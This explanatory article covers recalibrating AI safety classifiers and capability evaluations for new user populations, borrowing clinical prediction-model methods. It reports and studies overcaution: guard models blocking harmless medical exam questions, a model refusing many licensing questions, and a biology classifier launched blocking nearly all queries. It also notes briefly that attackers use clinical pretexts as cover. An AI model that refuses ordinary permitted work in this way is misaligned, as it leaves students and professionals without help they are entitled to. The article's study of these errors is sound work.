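# Recalibrating safety classifiers and dangerous-capability evaluations for new populations

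## What do a safety classifier and a capability evaluation measure, and what changes with the population?

Recalibrating a prediction tool means adjusting it so that its output fits people or cases other than those its makers tuned it on. Hospitals do this when they adopt a risk score from another country, and exam designers face a similar problem when they give an old test to new students. In AI safety, the problem arises with safety classifiers and dangerous-capability evaluations. A safety classifier, also called a guard model, scores a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation for harm, so that a company can pass it, block it or send it to a reviewer. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something seriously harmful, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers tune or run these tools on one set of users, traffic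 or participants (the source population) and later rely on them for another (the target population).

Suppose a company sells a study assistant to medical students and screens their questions with a guard model tuned on general chat. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment, which gave four general-purpose guard models 1,000 harmless questions from a US medical licensing exam dataset and 1,100 harmful medical queries on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal overdose. Meta's Llama-Guard-3-1B caught 98.6% of the harmful queries but also blocked 7.4% of the harmless questions, including a toxicology teaching question about which substances cause a brief loss of consciousness and how easily screening misses them. Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B blocked 3.8% of the harmless questions and ShieldGemma-2B blocked 5.3%. OpenAI's moderation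 service blocked only 0.2% of them, but it caught just 46% of the harmful queries.

These rates are rough. An appendix to the same paper reports 6.4% for Llama-Guard, 1.3% for ShieldGemma and 0.1% for OpenAI's service. The harmless set held only medical questions, so the experiment shows how often harmless questions are flagged in the new setting but has no general-chat rate for comparison.

### From a text to a decision

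A guard model is often a language model that answers a fixed question about a text with one of two words, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how that answer becomes a number. Before it prints a word, the model computes a raw value $z$ for every word it might print. Taking the values for the two label words and rescaling them so that they sum to one gives a probability for the text $x$:

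$$p(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

If the value for "unsafe" is 2 and the value for "safe" is 0, the score $p$ is 0.88. The difference between the two values, here 2, is the log-odds of harm, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Most repairs adjust the log-odds. Adding a constant to every item's log-odds changes the intercept, while multiplying them all by a factor changes the slope, which stretches or shrinks the spread of the scores. From here on, recalibration means changing only the intercept or the slope. Revision goes further and re-estimates how the model uses its inputs, for example by retraining it.

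A score blocks nothing until someone picks a decision threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an item. Li and colleagues cut ShieldGemma's score at 0.5. For Llama-Guard they simply read off whether the model printed "unsafe", which comes to nearly the same thing. Another common method starts from the number of false alarms that a company can tolerate. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, score a set $C$ of harmless prompts and place the threshold $\tau$ so that only a chosen share $\alpha$ of them exceeds it:

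$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x): x\in C\}\big)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores fall. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold is just below the ten highest scores. It depends as much on those 1,000 prompts as on the classifier, so harmless prompts from a different population may exceed it far more or far less often.

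Two rates describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it doesn't. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Neither the true-positive rate nor the false-positive rate depends on prevalence, the share of all items in a population that are harmful. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, depends on both rates and on prevalence.

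### Ranking and calibration are separate properties

Papers on classifiers most often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the threshold doesn't change it.

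*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition of calibration: among all cases to which a model assigns the same probability, the outcome should occur with that frequency. For example, 30% of the items that a guard model scores at 0.30 should be harmful. A reliability diagram plots the predicted probability against the observed frequency, and a well-calibrated model's curve stays near the diagonal.

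A classifier can rank items well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. If we subtract 3 from every log-odds of a perfectly calibrated classifier, an item at 0.80 drops to 0.17. The order of the items doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same, but the probabilities are now badly wrong, and a threshold of 0.5 catches only items that used to score above 0.95. If 2% of the traffic is harmful, a classifier that gives every item a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't distinguish harmful items from harmless ones.

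Real classifiers can also rank items well while their thresholds fail. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) follows a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a larger language model, through an update of that larger model. The same threshold flagged 1.01% of harmless items before the update and 15.12% after it, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The update changed the model rather than the users, but a new population can also shift scores past a fixed threshold while leaving their order almost intact. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector that reached an AUROC of 0.918 on one family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at its threshold.

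Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets. They used expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting verdicts into bins by the model's confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighting each by the number of items in its bin. One model, WildGuard, had an error of 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, so calibration measured on one dataset is weak evidence of calibration on the next. On jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to slip past safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate into one number) and a calibration error of 34.9%. A model that makes so few mistakes can only have an error that large if it gives many of its correct verdicts with too little confidence. Elsewhere Liu and colleagues mostly found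 too much confidence, so the direction of the error can also differ between kinds of traffic.

### The same classifier at two rates of harm

Both columns describe a classifier with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, applied to 100,000 items. They differ only in prevalence.

| | Prevalence 1 in 1,000 | Prevalence 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmful items flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
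| Harmful items missed | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless items flagged | 999 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 65% |

The same classifier produces nearly the same number of false alarms in both columns, because nearly all the traffic is harmless in each, but it produces more correct flags in the second setting. A reviewer there can treat a flag as probable cause for concern. In the first setting, eleven flags out of twelve are mistakes, so a rule that suspends an account after one flag would mostly suspend innocent people.

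Published tests often contain a higher proportion of harmful items than any product will ever receive. More than half of the items that Li and colleagues used were harmful, and about 94% of Llama-Guard's blocks in that test were correct. If its false-positive and false-negative rates stayed the same but only 1 in 1,000 items were harmful, which may still be high for a study assistant, about 1.3% of its blocks would be correct.

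### Four ways in which populations differ

Prevalence is only one of the things that can change. Write $x$ for what the classifier sees and $y$ for the correct label, harmful or harmless. A population is then a joint distribution $P(x,y)$, meaning a record of how often each input occurs with each label. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

$$P(x,y)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

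The first form combines the share of traffic that is harmful with what harmful and harmless items look like. The second combines how often each item appears with how likely it is to be harmful. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) defines two standard kinds of change by the factor that stays fixed.

*Prevalence shift*, also called label shift, changes $P(y)$ but not $P(x\mid y)$. For example, a company might add an identity check to its chatbot that drives away 19 in 20 of the people who send harmful requests, while the remaining harmful requests and the harmless ones look the same as before. The distribution of scores within each group then stays the same, and so do the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and AUROC. Precision falls, and calibration fails because every predicted probability is now too high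 by the same factor on the odds scale. Adjusting the intercept can correct this.

*Covariate shift* changes $P(x)$ and leaves $P(y\mid x)$ alone. The study assistant receives many more toxicology questions than a general chatbot does, but any given question is equally dangerous in both settings. The error rates can still change, because each is an average over topics. Suppose a guard model flags 0.5% of harmless everyday chat and 7.4% of harmless medical questions. If medical questions are 2% of the harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.6%. If they are 90%, it is about 6.7%, even though the model and the correct label for each question are the same. The miss rate can also rise or fall, depending on how well the model catches the kinds of harmful requests in the new mix. Clinical researchers use the term "case mix" for the make-up of a population by the traits that make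 its cases easier or harder.

Covariate shift also damages calibration. A classifier that output the true $P(y\mid x)$ for every input would stay calibrated, but real classifiers give the same score to inputs that differ in risk. Suppose 1,000 items in general chat score 0.30. Of these, 900 are everyday requests, 32% of them harmful, and 100 are toxicology questions, 12% of them harmful. Overall, exactly 30% are harmful, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated at that score on a reliability diagram for general chat. In the study assistant, nearly all the items scoring 0.30 are toxicology questions, so close to 12% are harmful. Chen, Joshi and colleagues warn about the same problem in medicine, where a model that is well calibrated over the whole population can be poorly calibrated within a subgroup. When a classifier moves to a new product, one subgroup of the old population can make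 up nearly all of the new one.

A rate averaged over all of a company's traffic can be a poor guide to what one group of users, such as medical students, will experience. Claude Fable 5 may be an example. Its developer, Anthropic, said at the model's launch in June 2026 that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the model 1,273 medical licensing questions, and it refused 222 (17.4%). Three other models each refused at most 0.4%. Preclinical science, which the first exam step covers, made up 92.3% of the refused questions and 45.1% of the answered ones. Anthropic's figure counts sessions and the paper's counts questions, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Okonkwo and colleagues also could not tell whether Anthropic's safety classifier caused the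 refusals, because Anthropic had described a handover to a weaker model and they saw no sign of one.

*Concept shift* changes $P(y\mid x)$ itself, so the same input becomes more or less likely to be harmful. Later sections call this a "changed relationship" or "changed mechanism". For example, about 40% of the harmful queries that Li and colleagues wrote carry a clinical or forensic pretext, such as a claim that the answer is for a toxicology report. In a population where only toxicologists make that claim, it suggests that the query is harmless, and a classifier can reasonably learn to score it low. Once attackers adopt the claim as cover, queries that contain it are more likely to be harmful. New tools can also cause concept shift, even if the users stay the same. When a user asks for an email to every address on a list, a plain chatbot produces a draft, but an assistant with access to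 an email account may send it.

Prevalence shift also alters $P(y\mid x)$, because any given request is less suspicious in a population with fewer malicious people. But it multiplies the odds of harm for all inputs by the same factor, which preserves their order. Concept shift here means a change that no common factor can account for, so that some inputs become riskier relative to others. It does more damage than prevalence shift. The classifier still gives each text its old score, so requests with the borrowed pretext pass with low scores and misses increase. If other inputs have become safer, their old high scores become false positives. Calibration errors differ in size, and sometimes in direction, across inputs. Lowering the threshold far enough would catch the new attacks but also block the toxicologists. The number of flags may not change at all, and without labels from the target population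 some shifts of this kind cannot be detected even in principle, as Chen and colleagues explain in their work on joint shifts.

In the fourth case, *policy difference*, the new deployer defines harm differently, so the correct label changes even though the users, their texts and the consequences stay the same. For example, a secondary school may forbid a discussion of drug doses that a medical school requires. False positives and misses change as soon as the new rules take effect, and good calibration against the old labels is weak evidence of good calibration against the new ones. Mathematically, this looks the same as concept shift, since $P(y\mid x)$ has changed. But the deployer can find the cause of a policy difference in its own rules and relabel old examples to match, whereas it has to discover a change in what users intend.

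*Poly-Guard* (2025), a test set built from organisations' own safety policies, gives some idea of the size of the effect. A guardrail it lists as LLM Guard had an average F1 score of 0.82 under California State University's policy and 0.43 under an American medical-education association's policy. The test items also differ between the two policies, so part of the gap may be because one set is harder.

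Anthropic fixed its biology classifier largely by changing the written rules. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many of them were harmless. In the weeks before it announced the update on 7 August, it rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to catch, exempted uses such as interpreting lab results and learning biology, and retrained the classifier on new data. Biology-related interventions fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the same figure for medical and biology questions in September, so the refusal rates that Okonkwo and colleagues measured probably no longer describe the product. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to the classifier becoming better at telling benign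 from dual-use questions, but it does not say how much came from that and how much from the new rules.

Moving to a new population usually involves several of these changes at once. Chen and colleagues note that labels and inputs often shift together, and they study a mixed case in which the harm rate and a few input features change but the distribution of everything else, given those, stays the same. Compared with general chat, the study assistant probably has a lower rate of malicious use, a different mix of topics, more honest professional language and a more permissive policy. A company that sees only a jump in blocked questions cannot tell which of these differences caused it. Even a measured change in the harm rate does not identify the cause, because covariate shift also changes the harm rate when riskier topics become more common.

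### Capability evaluations have the same problem and far less data

A capability evaluation measures either what a model can do by itself or how much it helps people. To measure what the model can do, evaluators run it on a set of problems, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and count how many it solves. To measure how much it helps, they randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and calculate the uplift, which is the difference in success rate between the two groups. A developer then weighs the results against a capability threshold, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

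That last step is a judgement, and a statistic rarely settles it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 sets out two levels of chemical and biological capability, CB-1 for weapons that already exist and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". A trial with lone amateurs would not measure how much the model helps a well-funded group, or the reverse.

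The split of $P(x,y)$ also applies to capability evaluations if $x$ stands for a person with certain skills, tools and a task, and $y$ for success. Using a trial of undergraduates to address a concern about trained chemists creates a case-mix problem, which is covariate shift. If the model later gains the ability to run laboratory software, the same person's chance of success changes, which is concept shift. A developer that sets a different capability threshold creates a policy difference. Estimating risk from uplift also requires knowing the share of real users who would attempt anything harmful, which an uplift trial does not measure.

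The two tools differ most in how many outcomes evaluators can observe. Llama-Guard wrongly blocked 74 of 1,000 harmless questions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5.8% to 9.0%. In a hypothetical trial with 50 people in each group, 15 succeed with the model and 10 without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, with an interval from about −7 to +27. If only ten people in each group resemble the target population, the estimate for that population may rest on five successes in total, too few to distinguish a changed relationship from chance. A company can pay reviewers to label another thousand items from a new product to check its classifier. Adding a thousand participants to a laboratory trial would cost far more, and their results would still be only a proxy for the outcome of concern, a real attack.

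## How is a classifier updated for new users?

The number of labelled items a company has from the new users largely determines how much of a classifier it can safely change. The smallest update changes one number, the threshold, and needs only harmless examples, while the largest retrains the whole model and can take thousands of labels. The usual advice in medicine is to recalibrate a model when the old and new data differ little and to revise it when they differ substantially, as summarised in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022).

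In the formulas below, $\ell(x)$ is the classifier's original log-odds of harm for item $x$, and $\ell'(x)$ is the updated value.

### Resetting the threshold on harmless items

This update leaves every score alone. The company sets the threshold from a false-positive budget $\alpha$, as before, but on $n$ harmless items from the target population. The new threshold is the $k$-th lowest of their scores:

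$$\tau=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) applies this rule to a detector for coordinated probing of web servers. With 299 harmless traffic streams and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the 297th score. A 1% budget needs at least 99 harmless items and a 0.1% budget needs at least 999, because with fewer the formula gives a rank above $n$.

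The rule assumes that the sampled items and future harmless items are exchangeable, which they are if both are random draws from the same population. Even then, it keeps the false-positive rate within $\alpha$ only on average over many possible samples, and a threshold set from a single sample can give a rate well above or below $\alpha$. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports 20 trials with a watermark detector. Each trial set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 randomly chosen items and measured the actual rate on the other 800. The actual rate ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the rate can vary this much without any change in the population. With 1,000 sampled items and an $\alpha$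 of 1%, the true rate would fall between roughly 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of samples.

A real change in the population causes larger errors. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a test of guardrails for AI agents, none of 192 harmless calibration replies exceeded the threshold for either of two models. On new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. The strict threshold also cut correct detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise found that thresholds set on 200 curated prompts exceeded their false-positive limit on real users' prompts. The harmless items used for calibration therefore have to come from the target population.

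Reviewers also have to confirm that the sample is harmless. Suppose that 2% of it is harmful and that those items have the highest scores. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would then miss half of the harmful items. Even with a harmless sample, the rule controls only false positives and leaves the miss rate unknown.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

Moving the threshold changes which items the classifier blocks but doesn't correct its probabilities. A company needs accurate probabilities if it sets its threshold by how harmful each kind of error is, or if it tells reviewers how likely a flag is to be right.

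When only prevalence has changed, Bayes' rule gives the repair exactly. The odds that an item is harmful are the odds of harm in the whole population, multiplied by how much more common such an item is among harmful items than among harmless ones. Prevalence shift leaves that second factor alone. If $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the source and target prevalence, the correction therefore takes out the old population's log-odds and puts in the new one's:

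$$\ell'(x)=\ell(x)-\log\frac{\pi_S}{1-\pi_S}+\log\frac{\pi_T}{1-\pi_T}$$

Suppose prevalence falls from 10% to 1%. The log-odds of 10% are −2.20 and those of 1% are −4.60, so the correction subtracts about 2.40 from every item's log-odds. A score of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, which become −2.40, or a probability of about 0.083. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.45, and 0.99 becomes 0.90. If the company keeps blocking items at a probability of 0.5, it now blocks only items that scored about 0.92 or more before the correction.

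The formula works only if the scores were calibrated in the source population and $\pi_S$ is the prevalence they reflect. For a trained classifier, this prevalence is usually the share of harmful items in its training set, which may be far higher than in any real traffic. If half the training items were harmful, moving to 1% prevalence means subtracting 4.60 from each score's log-odds.

The company may not know $\pi_T$. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from unlabelled target items with an iterative method called expectation-maximisation, or EM. It starts from the source prevalence, corrects every score to the current guess, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops moving:

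$$\pi^{(t+1)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p^{(t)}(x_i)$$

where $p^{(t)}(x_i)$ is item $i$'s score corrected to prevalence $\pi^{(t)}$. Take a classifier that gives only two scores. In source traffic a sixth of the items score 0.50 and the rest score 0.02, which averages to the true prevalence of 10%. In the target only a tenth score 0.50. The first average is 6.8%, the second 5.2%, and the guesses eventually settle at 1%.

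Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers from two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average, while the older approach of working back from the network's error rates gave 18.1%. Both estimates were too high, which put them closer to the training set's 50%. The correction still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when using the true share.

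Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed the error-rate approach further in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* and proved bounds on its error. They call it black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's verdicts. With two classes it comes down to one line of algebra. The share of target items that the classifier flags, $f_T$, is a mixture of true and false positives:

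$$f_T=\text{TPR}\cdot\pi_T+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi_T)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_T=\frac{f_T-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

The company measures the true-positive and false-positive rates on labelled source data and $f_T$ on unlabelled target data. In the two-score example, flagging everything that scores 0.50 gives a true-positive rate of 83.3% and a false-positive rate of 9.3%. The classifier flags 10% of the target, so the formula again gives a prevalence of 1%. With more than two classes, the formula becomes a set of linear equations, one for each class the classifier can predict.

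Black-box shift estimation works even when the scores are badly calibrated, whereas EM needs reasonably good probabilities. Lipton and colleagues state three assumptions: examples within each class are distributed the same way in both populations, every class in the target also occurs in the source, and the equations have a unique solution. For two classes, the third assumption requires the true-positive and false-positive rates to differ. The formula divides by the difference between these rates, so sampling error grows as the difference shrinks.

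When harm is rare, most of the risk comes from the first assumption. If the false-positive rate in the example had risen from 9.3% to 10% among the new users, the classifier would flag 10% of their traffic even if none of it were harmful, and the formula would still give an estimate of 1% harmful. EM depends on the same assumption, so neither method can distinguish an increase in harmful items from harmless items that score higher than before.

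Even when the assumption holds, a prevalence correction corrects only the error that the shift caused. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, ensured that the assumption held by resampling labelled test sets so that only the class frequencies changed. One of the models they tested was Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities over options its user defines. Jev had no training set for the task, so they used its average prediction on a development set in place of the source prevalence. On a hate-speech dataset, Jev was badly calibrated even before any shift, with a calibration error of 0.279. Under shift, EM alone lowered the error from 0.271 to 0.254. When they first recalibrated Jev on labelled data from the source population and then ran EM, the error fell to 0.071.

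### Fitting an intercept and a slope to labels

With labels from a random sample of the target population, a company can estimate the correction directly. Intercept recalibration adds one constant:

$$\ell'(x)=a+\ell(x)$$

A logistic regression keeps the old log-odds fixed and estimates only a constant $a$ to add to them. The fitted $a$ makes the average predicted probability equal the observed rate of harm. This method assumes that the differences between items' log-odds are still correct and that only the overall level is wrong.

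Under pure prevalence shift, $a$ should match the prevalence correction, but in practice the two can differ widely. In one of three medical examples in Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating prediction models*, a model predicting death after brain injury was developed on trial patients, of whom 24% died, and applied to survey patients, of whom 34% died. A prevalence correction would have added about 0.5 to every patient's log-odds, but the fitted intercept was −0.01. The model's predictions had already risen by the right amount on average, because more of the survey patients had the traits it associates with death. This was covariate shift rather than prevalence shift, so correcting for prevalence would have made the predictions too high.

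The next step up also fits a slope:

$$\ell'(x)=a+b\,\ell(x)$$

In machine learning this is known as Platt scaling, and in medicine as logistic recalibration. A slope below 1 brings predictions that are too extreme closer together, and a slope above 1 spreads out predictions that are too close together. In the brain-injury example the slope was 1.25, which means that patients at low risk died less often than predicted and patients at high risk died more often. The method assumes that the same correction suits every input. If the model overestimates the danger of toxicology questions and underestimates that of coding questions, no single slope will fix both.

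Temperature scaling is the special case with $a=0$ and $b=1/T$. For a guard model that chooses between two label words, it divides both raw values by $T$. At $T=2$, a score of 0.88 becomes 0.73. A score of 0.50 stays at 0.50 at any temperature, so temperature scaling cannot correct scores that are all too high. In the tests by Iqbal and colleagues, prevalence shift raised calibration error more for temperature-scaled scores than for raw scores in 31 of 35 model-dataset combinations. Contextual calibration instead adjusts the intercept, estimating a guard model's bias from its answer to an input without content.

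In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023) tested such a repair on later data. They applied a score for death from childhood pneumonia in Malawi to patients at 20 Kenyan hospitals. Its calibration intercept there was 0.81, so the odds of death were more than twice what it predicted. They fitted a new intercept and slope on 30,343 patients admitted up to 2018 and tested the result on 20,326 patients admitted from 2019 to 2021. The remaining intercept error was about 0.12 and the slope was 1.08. Ogero and colleagues stress that this is not perfect calibration, but an error of 0.12 is small, equivalent to predicting a risk of 10% when the true risk is 11%. A change in the patients may explain part of the remaining error, since the share with severe oxygen shortage had risen from 13% to 24%.

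### Why these updates leave the ranking alone

Take two items with $\ell(x_1)>\ell(x_2)$ and any positive slope $b$. Then

$$a+b\,\ell(x_1)>a+b\,\ell(x_2)$$

and since probability rises with log-odds, $x_1$ still scores higher. Tied items stay tied. AUROC therefore stays exactly the same, as *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* also notes. This limits what recalibration can achieve. Any threshold on the new scores corresponds to some threshold on the old ones, so recalibration cannot offer a combination of misses and false positives that wasn't already available.

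The proof holds only if everyone gets the same intercept and slope. Suppose a toxicology question has log-odds of 1.0 and a coding question has log-odds of 0.5. If the company adds 1 to the log-odds of coding questions only, the coding question rises to 1.5 and ranks above the toxicology question. AUROC over the combined traffic may then rise or fall, even though the ranking within each topic stays the same. A negative slope would reverse the order of all questions and turn an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

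Guard models that sort text into several kinds of harm are another exception. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, found that recalibrating a model with more than two outcomes can change how well it separates them. More outcomes also mean more parameters to estimate. Full intercept-and-slope recalibration estimates $k(k-1)$ parameters for $k$ outcomes, which is 2 for a yes-or-no classifier and 90 for one with ten categories.

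### Isotonic regression

A straight line on the log-odds scale may be the wrong shape. Scores may be accurate up to 0.6 and far too high above that, for example. Isotonic regression drops the line and assumes only that harm never becomes less likely as the score rises. It sorts the labelled target items by score and chooses fitted probabilities $m_1,\dots,m_n$ that solve

$$\min_{m_1\le m_2\le\dots\le m_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-m_i)^2$$

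where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. In practice, the algorithm averages neighbouring items wherever the labels run the wrong way. Suppose that six items in order of score have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so each gets 0.5, and the fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two items, but it creates ties, which can change AUROC. In the example, AUROC rises from 0.89 to 0.94 because one pair that was in the wrong order is now tied and counts as half correct. The method also needs many labels. In the example, it assigns probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 based on only two items each. When harm is rare, the sample may contain no harmful items across a wide range of low scores, and isotonic regression will then assign that whole range a risk of zero.

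### Revising the model and adding inputs

When the ranking itself is poor, the company has to change how the classifier uses its inputs. For a simple model with $p$ inputs, revision estimates every coefficient again:

$$\ell'(x)=a+\sum_{i=1}^{p}b_i x_i$$

Revising a neural guard model means fine-tuning it, or continuing its training on labelled items from the new population. Revision assumes much less about how the old and new populations are related, but it needs a large, representative sample of the new one.

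The number of labels needed varies greatly by task. Iqbal and colleagues measured how many DeBERTa-v3-large, an older and fairly small language model, needed before it beat the untuned Jev on F1 score. It needed between 100 and 250 labels to classify hate speech into three classes, and between 2,500 and 5,000 to sort requests to a home assistant into 64 types. The hate-speech figure is low partly because Jev was weak on that task. It also excludes the 1,921 labelled development items that the main training runs used to choose settings and a stopping point.

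Van Calster and colleagues describe a middle course between recalibration and full revision. It first recalibrates the model and then estimates only departures from the recalibrated coefficients, with a penalty on large ones:

$$\ell'(x)=a+b\,\ell(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{p}d_i x_i,\qquad \text{with penalty } \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{p} d_i^2$$

A large penalty weight $\lambda$ keeps the result close to plain recalibration, while a small one lets individual coefficients change to fit the data. The penalty improved calibration when tested on a model that predicts the outcome of an early pregnancy that ultrasound cannot locate. Fine-tuning a guard model with a penalty for changing its old weights follows the same idea.

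The largest update, extension, adds inputs that the original classifier didn't use. Van Calster and colleagues added the patient's progesterone level. A company might add the age of an account, the earlier turns of a conversation or the tools that the assistant can use. Extension can help when two requests have identical values for the old inputs but differ in risk, because no adjustment to the existing score can separate them. It requires the new input to be available when the classifier runs, which isn't always the case. At one hospital, 12.5% of the women had no progesterone measurement. Ogero and colleagues chose not to add inputs because they regard the result as close to a new model, which would need to be validated again in another population.

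### Choosing an update by closed testing

Vergouwe and colleagues offer a formal way to decide how far to go. Their procedure fits the candidate updates to the same labelled target sample and compares each simpler version with the full revision by a likelihood-ratio test:

$$G=2\,(\log L_{\text{revision}}-\log L_{\text{simpler}})$$

$L$ is the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed labels. If the simpler version is adequate, $G$ follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters in the revision. For a model with $p$ coefficients besides the intercept, the steps are:

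1. Choose a significance level, such as 0.05.
2. Test the revision against the original model, with $p+1$ degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, keep the original and stop.
3. Test the revision against the model with a new intercept, with $p$ degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept and stop.
4. Test the revision against the model with a new intercept and slope, with $p-1$ degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept and slope. Otherwise adopt the revision.

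Testing each update separately against the original model would make a false alarm more likely. The procedure updates the model only if the first test is significant, which keeps the rate of needless updates near the chosen level. In simulations where the original model was correct, the procedure updated it in 5% to 8% of runs when the chosen level was 5%.

Their prostate-cancer example shows the kind of error the procedure can prevent. A model used seven inputs to predict whether a tumour was indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Its developers had built it with data from 409 hospital patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. When Vergouwe and colleagues applied it to 278 men from a Rotterdam screening programme, 49% of whom had indolent cancer, it greatly underestimated their chances of having indolent cancer.

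| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Full revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters estimated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Remaining intercept error | 2.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first test gave a chi-square value of 326 with 8 degrees of freedom, so the original model clearly needed an update. The revision did not fit significantly better than a new intercept alone (chi-square 7.3 with 7 degrees of freedom, p = 0.40), so the procedure stopped there and added 2.58 to every patient's log-odds. This turns a prediction of 10% into 59%. The change in prevalence accounts for only about 1.37 of the 2.58, so correcting for prevalence alone would have made about half the adjustment.

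Full revision looked justified when compared only with the original model, but it overfitted, picking up chance patterns in the 278 men. The weight on one biopsy grade went from −0.05 to −1.74, and the weight on another changed sign. Vergouwe and colleagues used resampling to estimate how the revised model would perform on new patients and got a calibration slope of 0.86, which means its predictions were too extreme. When they fitted it to only the first 100 men, the slope was 0.76. The extra parameters did not improve AUROC.

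The procedure has weaknesses that matter more for AI than for medicine. Its first test assesses all the parameters together, so it can miss a modest shift in the intercept. A chi-square improvement in fit of 10 is highly significant with one degree of freedom (p = 0.002) but not with eight (p = 0.27). In a large sample, trivial differences become significant. With data on 2,019 feverish children, the procedure led to full revision of an infection model, which raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.77. A company with 100,000 labels would find nearly any difference significant, so it should also measure how much each update improves results on held-out data.

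A neural guard model also has far too many weights for these tests. The procedure still suits a small logistic model on top of a guard model, with inputs such as the guard model's score for each harm category and the user's language. For fine-tuning, a comparison on held-out target items has to replace the chi-square test.

### The case for light updates when labels are few

Every parameter that a company estimates from a small sample adds noise. When harm is rare, the standard error of a new intercept is at least about $1/\sqrt{h}$, where $h$ is the number of harmful items in the labelled sample. With 25 harmful items, the standard error is at least about 0.2, which is small compared with a shift of 2.40. A revision has to estimate all its coefficients from a sample with the same 25 harmful items.

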